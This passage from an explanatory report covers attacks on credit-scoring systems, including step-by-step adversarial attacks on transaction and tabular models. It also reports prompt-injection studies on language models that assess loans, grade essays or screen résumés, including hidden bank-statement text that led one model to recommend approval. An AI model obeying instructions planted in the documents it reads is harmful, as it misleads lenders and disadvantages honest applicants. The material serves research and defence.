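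The comparison between a series of payments and a text has limits. Neighbouring purchases may be unrelated, and there is no good test of whether two series of payments "mean" the same thing. An applicant also can't change a past payment in the bank's records, but can buy something new, which is like adding a word to the end of the text.

Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested how such purchases could affect a model's predictions. They used data from three large financial institutions for four tasks: predicting a customer's age group (two tasks), whether a customer would leave the bank, and whether a customer would default on consumer credit. The default data covered 332,216 clients.

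The researchers trained the bank's model on 65% of the data and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35%. The most effective realistic attack then worked as follows:

1. The attacker adds some random transactions to the end of a client's record.
2. The attacker calculates how the surrogate's loss L changes with the embedding e of an added transaction, and moves the embedding a small step in the direction that raises the loss: e′ = e + ε · sign(∂L/∂e).
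3. No real transaction has exactly this embedding, so the attacker picks the one whose embedding is closest.
4. After doing this for the added transactions, the attacker submits the whole record to the bank's model.

Other versions of the attack replaced transactions within the record or used a language model trained on transactions to suggest plausible ones. The table gives the share of the bank model's default predictions that stayed the same. In the first column, the bank and the attacker both used GRUs, a kind of recurrent network. In the second, the bank used an LSTM, another recurrent network, and the attacker used a convolutional network. In the third, the attacker had full access to the bank's GRU.

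| Attack | Same kind of network | Different kinds | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, six transactions added | 44% | 64% | 14% |
| Gradient, transactions replaced | 67% | 76% | 2% |
| Language model, six transactions added | 73% | 65% | 80% |
| Language model, transactions replaced | 78% | 84% | 79% |

The six-purchase attack left 44% of the GRU's predictions unchanged, whether or not they were right. Fursov and colleagues call this measure "adversarial accuracy" and describe it as the share still classified correctly, but their formula counts all unchanged predictions. The GRU was 86% accurate before the attack, and some of the 56% of predictions that flipped may have gone from wrong to right. Its true accuracy after the attack could therefore be anywhere from about 30% to 58%.

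Flips in either direction also counted as successes, but only a change from "will default" to "will repay" helps an applicant get a loan. Suppose the model had originally predicted default for 10% of clients. Then at most 10 of the 56 flips per 100 clients could have helped an applicant, and at least 46 would have made reliable clients look risky. The paper doesn't report the two kinds of flip separately, so it doesn't show how many bad loans the attack would have produced.

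It isn't clear how much adding six purchases changed a client's record. The paper gives an average of 268 transactions per client in the default data, but its total of 3,117,026 transactions works out to only about nine per client. Six additions would be a small change to a record of 268 transactions but a drastic change to a record of nine.

An attacker doesn't need to spend much on added purchases. On one of the age datasets, the researchers appended a single transaction and limited its amount. Even under the tightest limit, the attack changed 91% of predictions, and higher limits didn't consistently make it stronger. The model's predictions depended mostly on the type of merchant.

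### Can a bank spot the extra purchases?

Fursov and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones, using equal numbers of each. On the default data, its accuracy was 100% against the gradient attack that added transactions and 98.8% against the language model attack that did the same. It failed only when the language model replaced existing transactions, where its accuracy was 42.2%, worse than guessing. An ordinary applicant can't carry out that attack, because the bank keeps the record.

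The gradient attack was probably easy to detect because it repeatedly used the same few merchant types. On one of the age datasets, only 11% of the transactions it added were with merchant types already in the customer's record, compared with 58% of those added by the language model. However, the detector was trained on the attacks it was tested against, and nobody tried to fool the detector and the credit model at the same time.

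A later contest let attackers and defenders respond to each other. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, released a new set of bank records in which 4% of clients had defaulted. Each client had at least 300 transactions, and attackers could change up to ten, keeping the amounts normal for that type of merchant. Attackers tried to lower a model's AUC, so making good clients look risky counted here too.

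With full access to a neural network, the best attackers brought its AUC down to about 0.25, which means it usually rated defaulters as safer than people who repaid. This took about two weeks. Against unfamiliar models that other participants had built, attacks lowered the AUC by only about 0.05 on average. The researchers' follow-up tests give a clear picture of why:

| Model under attack | AUC with no attack | Attack built on the neural network | Attack built on the boosted trees |
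|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.704 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.378 |
| Boosted trees with a filter | 0.753 | 0.756 | 0.716 |

Boosted trees are a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The single boosted model did as badly as the neural networks once the attacker had a copy of it, although Zaytsev and colleagues call boosted trees more robust. The protection came from keeping the model secret and from the filter, which removed suspicious transactions before the record reached the model.

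The attacks in the 2021 study transferred better, probably because the attacker's surrogate was the same kind of network as the bank's model and was trained on data from the same bank. Few applicants could get thousands of other customers' records to train such a surrogate.

### Language models that read whole applications

A lender can also give an application to a language model and ask for a risk assessment. The model reads the applicant's statements, uploaded files and data from other services as one long text, which leaves it open to prompt injection. An applicant can plant an instruction in the application instead of searching for a synonym that happens to push a score over a threshold.

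Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber published *PIBench* in June 2026 for Taktile, a company that sells software to lenders. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this task. They wrote 53 attacks, some blunt and some subtle, and placed them in messages, form fields, file names, documents and the output of other software. A model passed if it rated the risky applicant as high risk, didn't recommend approval and didn't leak private data.

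They ran every test with and without a defence that Taktile itself provides. It puts tags around all the text that came from outside the lender and tells the model to treat that text as information, never as instructions. These are the average shares of attacks that the models resisted:

| Provider | Models | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Anthropic | 5 | 95.8% | 98.9% |
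| Google | 6 | 85.3% | 95.2% |
| All | 16 | 93.2% | 97.7% |

Five models resisted every attack even without tags. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, resisted 72.7% of attacks without tags and 91.8% with them. In one case, a bank statement contained hidden text that contradicted the applicant's real credit score. Without tags, Gemini 2.5 Flash relied on the hidden text and recommended approval, but with tags it ignored the text and recommended rejection.

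Most of the attacks that still worked with tags were subtle ones in uploaded documents. Some contained no instructions and were just forged reports that explained away the applicant's problems. Tags can't do much about these reports, because a false claim is still information. A forged report might fool a human underwriter too, so part of the remaining risk is ordinary document fraud.

The tags caused no false alarms on 25 harmless applications with suspicious-looking wording, such as a company name containing "Override". But each model processed each application only about once, and a lender would want a much larger test.

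Taktile has an interest in showing that the danger is real and that its product reduces it. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that prompt injection could cost a lender $8 million to $20 million a year, but the scenario is hypothetical. It assumes 50,000 applications a year, averaging $250,000 each, with attacks turning 1% of them into wrongful approvals. To reach that 1% at the models' average failure rate of 6.8% without tags, about 15% of all applications would have to contain an attack.

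The benchmark may also make the models look safer than they are, because its attacks were fixed in advance. The Laya experiment on adversarial training showed that an attacker who can try many strings and keep the best one succeeds far more often.

### Do independent tests agree?

Two independent studies from 2026 tested similar attacks in other settings. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, had language models grade 72 student essays and 72 research papers, some with added text demanding full marks. In about 40,000 trials, the additions raised the scores from the three strongest model families by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. The exception among them was Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its scores for long papers by over 10 points when a wordy demand came at the beginning or in the middle. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, raised its scores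 by nearly 20 points on average.

This fits the PIBench finding that the choice of model matters a great deal. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that lenders could search a model's written reasoning for remarks about suspicious text. In the grading study, however, the stronger models mentioned the injection in only 1.4% of trials, even though they usually resisted it. Tags and a warning may make such remarks more common, but Wanjura and colleagues advise against relying on them.

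In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank ten invented job candidates to see what happens when several cheat at once. When all ten were equally qualified and one added a sentence of praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by 4.2 places on average, and GPT-4o-mini by 0.6. The gain shrank as more candidates added praise, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 it was close to zero once about eight of the ten had.

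Baxi and colleagues conclude that the trick is less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, though not in every case they tested. In a group where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, a less experienced candidate who added a direct instruction rose 6.5 places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. If the model had otherwise ranked everyone by experience, that candidate would have gone from about eighth place to first or second.

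A wording trick could work for every loan applicant who uses it if the lender approves everyone below a certain risk score. Job candidates, by contrast, compete for a fixed number of places, so a trick that they all use helps none of them.

### Has anyone done this to a real lender?

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of an applicant deceiving a real lender's model by rewording an application, making extra purchases or hiding instructions in a document. People have tried hidden instructions outside lending. Wanjura and colleagues mention researchers who hid them in manuscripts to get favourable peer reviews, and Baxi and colleagues mention job seekers who put invisible text in their résumés.

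The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack on a lender. A loan that goes bad after a successful manipulation looks much like any other default, and a lender that discovered the manipulation would have little reason to publicise it. But the attack can only work where a model processes the applicant's text and its recommendation influences the decision. At the Chinese lender, for example, the applicant would still have to pass an interview with a loan officer.

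## Can altered figures flip a loan decision?

Most credit models score applicants from figures such as income, debts and past payments. In experiments, altering a few of these figures has flipped many decisions. But the strongest results assume an attacker who knows the model or can query its score thousands of times, and many of the altered records describe applicants who couldn't exist.

### What makes an altered record valid

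Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month towards debts, for a debt ratio of 20%. An attacker finds that the model would approve the loan if the ratio were 15%. Changing only that number produces an impossible record, because 1,000 divided by 5,000 isn't 15%. The applicant would have to claim an income of about $6,667 or debt payments of $750, and either change could affect other features.

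Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tables of data. They sort the rules for a valid record into three types:

- The attack may alter only mutable features, meaning those the applicant is able to change. A date of birth is fixed, and so is a risk grade that the bank assigns.
- Each value must have the right type and range. An age has to be a whole number between 0 and 120, for example.
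- Related features must agree, so total debt has to equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

These rules are stricter than the constraints on a text attack. A spammer can change any word in a message, and a misspelt word usually leaves the message readable. An applicant controls only some of the features, and even a small error makes a debt ratio incorrect. However, a program can check these rules exactly, while a text attacker has to estimate whether the changes preserved the meaning.

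Neither kind of check guarantees that the correct label is unchanged. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, but it describes a riskier applicant, so a model that then rejects the loan is probably right. Likewise, someone who actually pays off a debt may become a good borrower, in which case approving them is correct.

Only 6 of the 53 studies considered whether the true label stayed the same after the change. More studies addressed mutability (33), types and ranges (38), and relations between features (28), but only 13 enforced all three. The review also describes an objection from Kireev and others that a feasible change which gets the attacker what they want is a threat whether or not the label changes. That makes sense from the attacker's side, but the lender hasn't lost anything if the change makes the applicant likely to repay.

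### A bank's overdraft system

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tests a system that the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas built. When a payment would take a customer's account below zero, the system either approves the overdraft or recommends rejection. A bank employee reviews each recommended rejection and can overrule it, but approvals are automatic, so an attacker who gets an approval also avoids human review.

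The model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 500 decision trees. It used 46 features, 16 of which could be changed. The data covered 400,000 requests, and the model classified 80% of the test requests correctly.

The researchers first tried three standard attacks. The Papernot attack works through the yes-or-no tests in one tree of a random forest, changing features until the tree's output changes. It then moves on to the next tree, and continues until the forest's decision flips. The other two attacks, PGD and CW2, need gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked this surrogate.

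| Attack | Decisions flipped | Average distance from original record | Flipped decisions with a possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 74.86% | 10.64 | 0% |
| PGD | 17.30% | 0.10 | 0% |
| CW2 | 80.00% | 0.37 | 0% |

PGD moved records by an average distance of only 0.10, but keeping the changes small didn't help, because a tiny change to one figure is enough to break an exact relation with another.

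A model that resists these attacks may not resist valid ones. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables, found no relation between resistance to the two kinds of attack in models with ordinary training.

Adding the rules to an existing attack wasn't enough either. Ghamizi and colleagues changed the Papernot attack to leave immutable features alone, check ranges and try to update related features. The modified attack flipped 25.85% of decisions and produced valid records in 0.20% of cases, but none of the valid records flipped a decision.

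### How CoEvA2 searches for possible records

The researchers then built CoEvA2, a genetic search with four objectives. It minimises

fitness(x) = 2p(x) + d(x, x₀) + 100/a(x) + 1,000v(x),

where x₀ is the original record and x the altered one. The term p is the model's probability for the correct decision, which is rejection. The distance between the two records is d, the overdraft requested is a, and v measures how badly the record breaks the rules. If a rule says that 3f must be at least g, for instance, a record that falls short by 2 gets a penalty based on that 2, and one that obeys the rule gets none.

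The weights came from the bank's priorities. Validity gets by far the largest weight because an impossible record is useless. The size of the overdraft, which determines how much the bank could lose, gets the second largest.

For each rejected request, the search works as follows:

1. It makes 40 versions of the record with random values for the mutable features, within the permitted types and ranges.
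2. It compares versions in pairs and keeps the one with the lower fitness score.
3. It combines features from the survivors to make new versions.
4. It randomly changes some features in the new versions, then returns to step 2, for 10,000 rounds in total.

Invalid versions can survive the early rounds. This lets the search pass through impossible records on the way to possible ones.

Ghamizi and colleagues ran the search from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected. They also removed objectives to see what each one contributed. The table gives the share of starting requests for which each version of the search succeeded:

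| Result | All four objectives | Without distance | Without overdraft size | Validity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record | 58.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Decision flipped | 27.1% | 31.18% | 18.79% | 57.15% |
| Both | 17.2% | 0% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 | 8.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The distance objective was essential, although the bank's rules don't require an altered record to resemble the original. The original is a real customer's record that satisfies every rule, so valid alternatives are easier to find near it. Without the objective on overdraft size, the search flipped slightly more decisions with valid records, but the overdrafts were too small to matter.

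The full search succeeded for 8.45% of the starting requests, or about 340. The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but most are variants of the same few hundred attacks. The search returns up to 40 versions for each starting request, so 340 successes could produce up to 13,600 examples.

The successful searches also raised the overdraft to the system's maximum, which the paper gives as 10⁸ currency units. A record requesting a 100-million overdraft may satisfy every formal rule, but it looks implausible, and bank staff should notice it. Only 11 of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues considered plausibility.

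The experiment also gave the attacker unusual powers. The attack can score 40 versions of a request in each of 10,000 rounds, or up to 400,000 in total, and it needs the model's probability each time. A customer normally learns only whether a payment went through. Ghamizi and colleagues describe the attacker as a third party who can modify customers' profiles as well as the requested amount, which sounds more like a hacker or an insider than a customer who wants a larger overdraft.

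### What the retraining test showed

The researchers then added 4,000 successful examples to the training data, labelled as requests to reject, and retrained the model. When they ran CoEvA2 again from 4,000 new starting requests, it found no successful examples.

The retrained model's resistance to the attack is encouraging, but it was tested only against that same attack under similar conditions. In the text experiments, adversarial training often left a model open to other attacks. The paper also gives no accuracy for the retrained model on ordinary requests, so the model could be resisting the attack by rejecting far more customers, which the bank wouldn't want.

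A search can also fail because it stops too early. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, used CoEvA2's successor, MOEVA, against models that detect botnet traffic (messages from networks of hijacked computers). One model still caught 94.0% of the botnet traffic after 100 rounds of search, but less than 40% after 200 rounds and none after 1,000.

### Faster attacks that obey the rules

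MOEVA is slow, although *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art among search-based attacks that respect such rules. Simonetto and colleagues made a faster attack that tries a gradient method first and runs MOEVA on the same record only if that fails. In the gradient method, the attacker changes the record in the direction that most increases the model's error, with a penalty for breaking rules, then recalculates any feature that depends exactly on others. In the debt example, raising the income would automatically lower the ratio.

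They tested the attack on Lending Club data, which covered 1.2 million loans. They treated 19 features under the platform's control as immutable and enforced ten relations between features. The attacker had full access to each of five neural networks. These are the shares of bad loans that each network identified, before and after adversarial training:

| Network | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
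|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Requiring altered figures to obey the rules doesn't protect a model from an attacker who knows it well. Four of the five networks missed nearly every bad loan under attack. The repair step sometimes made the attack much more effective. Under the gradient part of the attack, TabNet identified 30.4% of bad loans without the repair step and 6.3% with it.

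Adversarial training worked very well for two networks and very badly for two others. The retrained TabNet identified no bad loans even when nobody attacked it, which is much worse than having no defence.

### The 2026 Lending Club study

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, September 2026) compared several attacks and defences on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans, using a logistic regression model, a neural network and a transformer. The attacks could change four figures, the applicant's annual income, debt ratio, card balance and share of available credit in use, and two categories, the loan's purpose and the postcode.

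FGSM moves each figure by a fixed amount in the direction that makes repayment look more likely. PGD does this in 40 smaller steps within the same limit. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum whether or not this helps the applicant, so it resembles data errors more than fraud.

These are the shares of defaults that the models caught after ordinary training:

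| Attack | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| FGSM | 65.0% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| PGD | 65.0% | 69.7% | 65.6% |
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 75.1% | 50.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 73.7% | 74.8% | 73.9% |

For logistic regression, FGSM lowered the share of defaults caught from 75.8% to 65.0%, so the model missed about 1,300 more defaults in a test set of roughly 62,600 loans. FGSM and PGD gave identical results because a logistic regression model uses the same weights for every applicant. The best direction for the attack therefore never changes, and PGD's 40 small steps end up in the same place as FGSM's single large one.

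The changes could be large. FGSM could move a figure by up to a tenth of its full range, and incomes in the raw data ran from zero to $8.7 million. A tenth of that range is $870,000, but the researchers removed outliers first, so the real limit was probably much lower. Even if the highest remaining income was $250,000, the attack could add $25,000 to an applicant's income, when the median income was $64,000.

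The study also doesn't describe a rule that ties the debt ratio to income. If an attack changes both by fixed amounts, they will be consistent only by chance, and a lender could catch many of the altered records with a simple calculation. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't fully capture what is feasible or how lenders verify information.

Possible data leakage is another reason to treat the absolute figures with caution. Simonetto and colleagues warn that most ready-made versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome into the training features. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed the loan's issue date to avoid leakage, but their models' AUC was about 0.90 on Lending Club, compared with only about 0.70 when they repeated the study on loans from Prosper. Such a high score is a reason to check the remaining features for leaks.

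### Why the models did better under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues then trained the models on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered records. After training on FGSM examples, all three models had a higher AUC on attacked data than on unaltered data:

| Model | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, FGSM | FGSM training, unaltered | FGSM training, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
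| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.897 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.980 |

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the figures by a fixed amount, which models trained on these attacks learn to recognise. DeepFool's changes vary in size and stay close to the decision boundary. Training on them gave a smaller gain than training on FGSM or PGD, but the researchers regard it as a real improvement in the boundary.

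The results suggest that recognising the shift was especially useful because only the defaulters' records had it. The attacks aimed to make bad loans look good, and each model correctly classified exactly the same share of good borrowers with and without FGSM. A model that could spot an altered record could therefore identify a defaulter, whereas in real life some people who exaggerate their income do repay.

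The logistic regression results also imply that the researchers didn't run a new attack on the retrained model. FGSM moves every figure in the direction that lowers a logistic regression model's risk estimate, so a new attack can't increase the number of defaults the model catches. Yet after FGSM training, the model caught 71.0% of defaults in unaltered data and 86.8% in attacked data. The altered records were probably designed to fool the original model. An attacker who studied the retrained model could lower its risk estimate by shifting the same figures in the opposite direction, which might even mean reporting a lower income.

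Training a model on one attack didn't reliably protect it against others. Training on FGSM or PGD gave almost no extra protection against salt-and-pepper noise, and training on the noise didn't help against FGSM or PGD. Against DeepFool, FGSM training raised the share of defaults that logistic regression caught from 56.2% to 74.5%, but lowered the neural network's share from 75.1% to 62.9%. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more balanced results.

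Niewzwaag and colleagues say that the model lost little performance on unaltered data in gaining this robustness, and the AUC supports this claim. But at the threshold they used, the FGSM-trained transformer caught only 68.4% of defaults among unaltered records, down from 75.9%, even though its overall accuracy rose. A lender could catch some of the missed defaults by lowering the threshold for rejection, but would also turn away more good borrowers.

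### Fraud that doesn't need an attack on the model

An applicant who earns $40,000 can forge a payslip for $60,000 without knowing anything about the lender's model, because it's obvious that a higher income helps. If the lender doesn't check incomes, the applicant has little reason to search for the smallest change that works. If the lender confirms the exact figure with the employer, even a small lie fails. Knowing the model helps most when the lender checks incomes but ignores small differences, for example those of less than 10%.

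A stolen identity is a different problem because the figures may all be true. The income, debts and payment history belong to a real person with good credit, so the record passes every consistency rule and the model may correctly predict that this person would repay. Adversarial training can't fix that, so the lender has to check that the applicant is the person in the record.

Lenders can also limit attacks by verifying the figures. If a lender takes card balances from a credit report and income from a bank or employer, the applicant can't alter those figures on the form. Two of the four figures in the 2026 study concern card debt, which lenders can often check against a credit report. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend consistency rules and outside verification alongside adversarial training, especially for the features that influence the model most.

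Like spammers, real fraudsters get less feedback than attackers in experiments. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) describe the difficulties for card fraud in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*. Each test needs a stolen or cloned card, which costs money, and the bank may block it. The fraudster can't see some of the features the detector uses, such as the recent rate of fraud at a payment terminal. Even an approved payment doesn't prove that the attack worked, because investigators may block the card later. A loan applicant faces similar problems, and probably can't submit thousands of applications to see which ones pass.

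Lunghi and colleagues cite worldwide payment fraud losses of $9.84 billion in 2011 and $32.39 billion in 2020. These figures cover payments rather than loan applications, so they don't show how much lenders lose to forged documents or stolen identities. They also don't separate ordinary fraud from attempts to fool a model.

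## What must lenders do about manipulation, and does explaining decisions invite it?

The EU's AI Act is the only one of the main European and US rules on credit decisions that mentions inputs designed to fool a model, and its duty to guard against them doesn't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Other rules already entitle refused applicants to reasons for the decision. Those reasons can help someone manipulate a model, but how much they help depends on which features the model uses and how hard they are to fake.

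### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud (Annex III).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) keep a system on the high-risk list even if a loan officer has the final say. They cover ordinary consumer loans and mortgages, but not holiday loans. They also exclude loans to companies, even if the lender assesses the owner who backs the loan. Much of the lending in which models process text about small businesses may therefore fall outside the rules.

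The fraud exception covers a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered bank statements, as long as detecting fraud is its main purpose. It applies even if the lender later uses the tool's output to assess creditworthiness. A detector for manipulated applications can therefore be exempt from the Act's robustness duty, but the scoring model can't. However, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a lender that combines the two in one product might lose the exception.

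According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical measures must include, where appropriate, ways to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These are called adversarial examples in both the article and the research. This robustness duty falls mainly on the system's developer, which may be a software company rather than the lender.

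A loan applicant may not count as an unauthorised third party, because applicants are entitled to submit applications. Someone who hides an instruction in a bank statement fits the description fairly well. Someone who makes a few extra card purchases to raise their score fits it less well, although those purchases are inputs designed to cause a mistake. An applicant who pays off a debt doesn't cause a mistake.

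Article 15 also sets no minimum level of robustness, such as a limit on how many more bad loans a model may miss under attack. Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that following these standards counts as complying with the Act. But the only standard published by October 2026 was about quality management, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

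The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the standards were late. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old, easily manipulated scoring model for years without breaching Article 15.

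### European rules on automated decisions

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to credit scoring. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the applicant explicitly consents. When relying on a contract or consent, the lender must let the applicant ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

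The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, but it wouldn't reveal how it weighted her data. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

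The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the court explained what this means, in a case about a customer refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and a complicated formula is not enough. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be sufficient.

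None of this mentions manipulation. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, comes closer by requiring lenders to verify the information they use to assess creditworthiness, if necessary against independent documents. That helps against false figures, though the directive doesn't discuss attacks on models.

### The US position in 2026

In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to explain refusals. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule. A written refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell applicants that they can get them within 30 days if they ask within 60. Lenders must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

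A notice can still be vague about what to change. The official commentary on the rule allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. It also doesn't require the lender to reveal the threshold.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued a circular on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but this left the duties themselves in place. The bureau then amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. The three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, concern discrimination claims, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes. None of them concerns the reasons for a refusal.

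Bank supervisors also replaced their advice on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 examination guide on credit scoring models.

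The new guidance recommends testing models before use and comparing their predictions with outcomes, which could expose manipulation indirectly. If a model predicts that 5% of a group will default and 8% do, the bank should investigate, and might find that applicants had learned to game the model. But the advice on testing, validation and monitoring doesn't mention deliberate manipulation, and by the time borrowers default, the bank has already made the bad loans. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the language models that are exposed to prompt injection.

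| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Main duty | Mentions manipulated inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Resist errors and attacks | Yes |
| GDPR, rules on automated decisions | In force | Explain the logic and allow human review | No |
| Regulation B, rules on refusals | In force | Give specific, principal reasons | No |
| US model risk guidance | Current, but not enforceable | Test, validate and monitor models | Not in its advice on these steps |

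### What a refusal tells an attacker

If a refusal notice lists the lender's main reasons, the applicant learns which features matter. An attacker would otherwise have to query the model to get this information.

An explanation of what would have changed the result can reveal even more. "You would have been approved with $400 more in savings" gives the feature, the direction and the distance to the decision boundary. An attack such as DeepFool searches for much the same information. An applicant could use it to manipulate the model, but it is also useful advice to someone who intends to save $400.

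The amount of feedback matters too. A refused applicant usually gets only one explanation per application. But the European Commission's draft describes tools that give applicants "dynamic feedback" on how their answers may affect the chance of approval. It places these tools outside the high-risk category if they play no part in the credit assessment. If such a tool used the lender's real model and set no limit on attempts, an applicant could use it to run a score-based black-box attack.

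US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and they still rely on credit scores, which suggests that ordinary refusal notices haven't made the scores useless. But those notices are often vague, and most of the scores use payment records that applicants can't easily alter.

### A worked example of gaming

In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues analysed what happens when people know a classifier's rule and can spend money or effort to change their features. In their example, a school finds that the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do. If the school selects pupils on that basis, parents can improve their child's chances by buying books nobody reads.

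The lender moves first by choosing a rule. An applicant whose real features are x then chooses the features to present, y, that maximise

g × f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if not, g is what approval is worth to the applicant, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. The lender wants a rule that gives the right answer for x even though it sees only y.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has at least $5,000 in savings on the day they apply, and that this would be the right rule if nobody gamed it. Approval saves each applicant $200 compared with their next best offer. Someone with $4,600 can borrow $400 for two weeks, for a fee of $10 per $100, and put it in their account. They pay $40 to save $200, so they come out $160 ahead.

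Anyone with at least $3,000 can do this without losing money, because they need to borrow at most $2,000, which costs $200. In practice, the threshold has fallen to $3,000. The lender can respond by raising the official threshold to $7,000. Someone with $5,000 can then just afford to reach it, while anyone with less would pay more than approval is worth.

| Real savings | Threshold of $5,000, no gaming | Threshold of $5,000, with gaming | Threshold of $7,000, with gaming |
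|---|---|---|---|
| $2,800 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| $4,600 | Refused | Approved, at a cost of $40 | Refused |
| $5,500 | Approved | Approved | Approved, at a cost of $150 |
| $7,200 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The lender now makes the right decisions again, but an applicant with $5,500 has to pay $150 for an approval that used to be free. If they don't know the trick, or think it's dishonest, the lender refuses them even though they qualify. If qualified applicants' savings were spread evenly between $5,000 and $9,000, half of those applicants would have to borrow, at an average cost of $100, or be refused.

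*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calls this cost to qualified people the social burden. It shows that a lender that defends itself by raising its threshold increases the burden, and that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. In the example, someone who can borrow from a relative for free can reach the threshold more easily than someone who relies on a payday lender.

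*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that keeping the rule secret can make a lender's decisions less accurate. If the lender in the example hides its $7,000 threshold, the applicant with $5,500 may not realise they have to borrow to reach it, and the lender loses a good customer.

This simplified analysis assumes that applicants know the rule and what each change will cost, and that the lender can predict their response. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to choose a nearly optimal rule for some simple kinds of cost, but showed that the problem is computationally hard in general.

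### Gaming or improvement?

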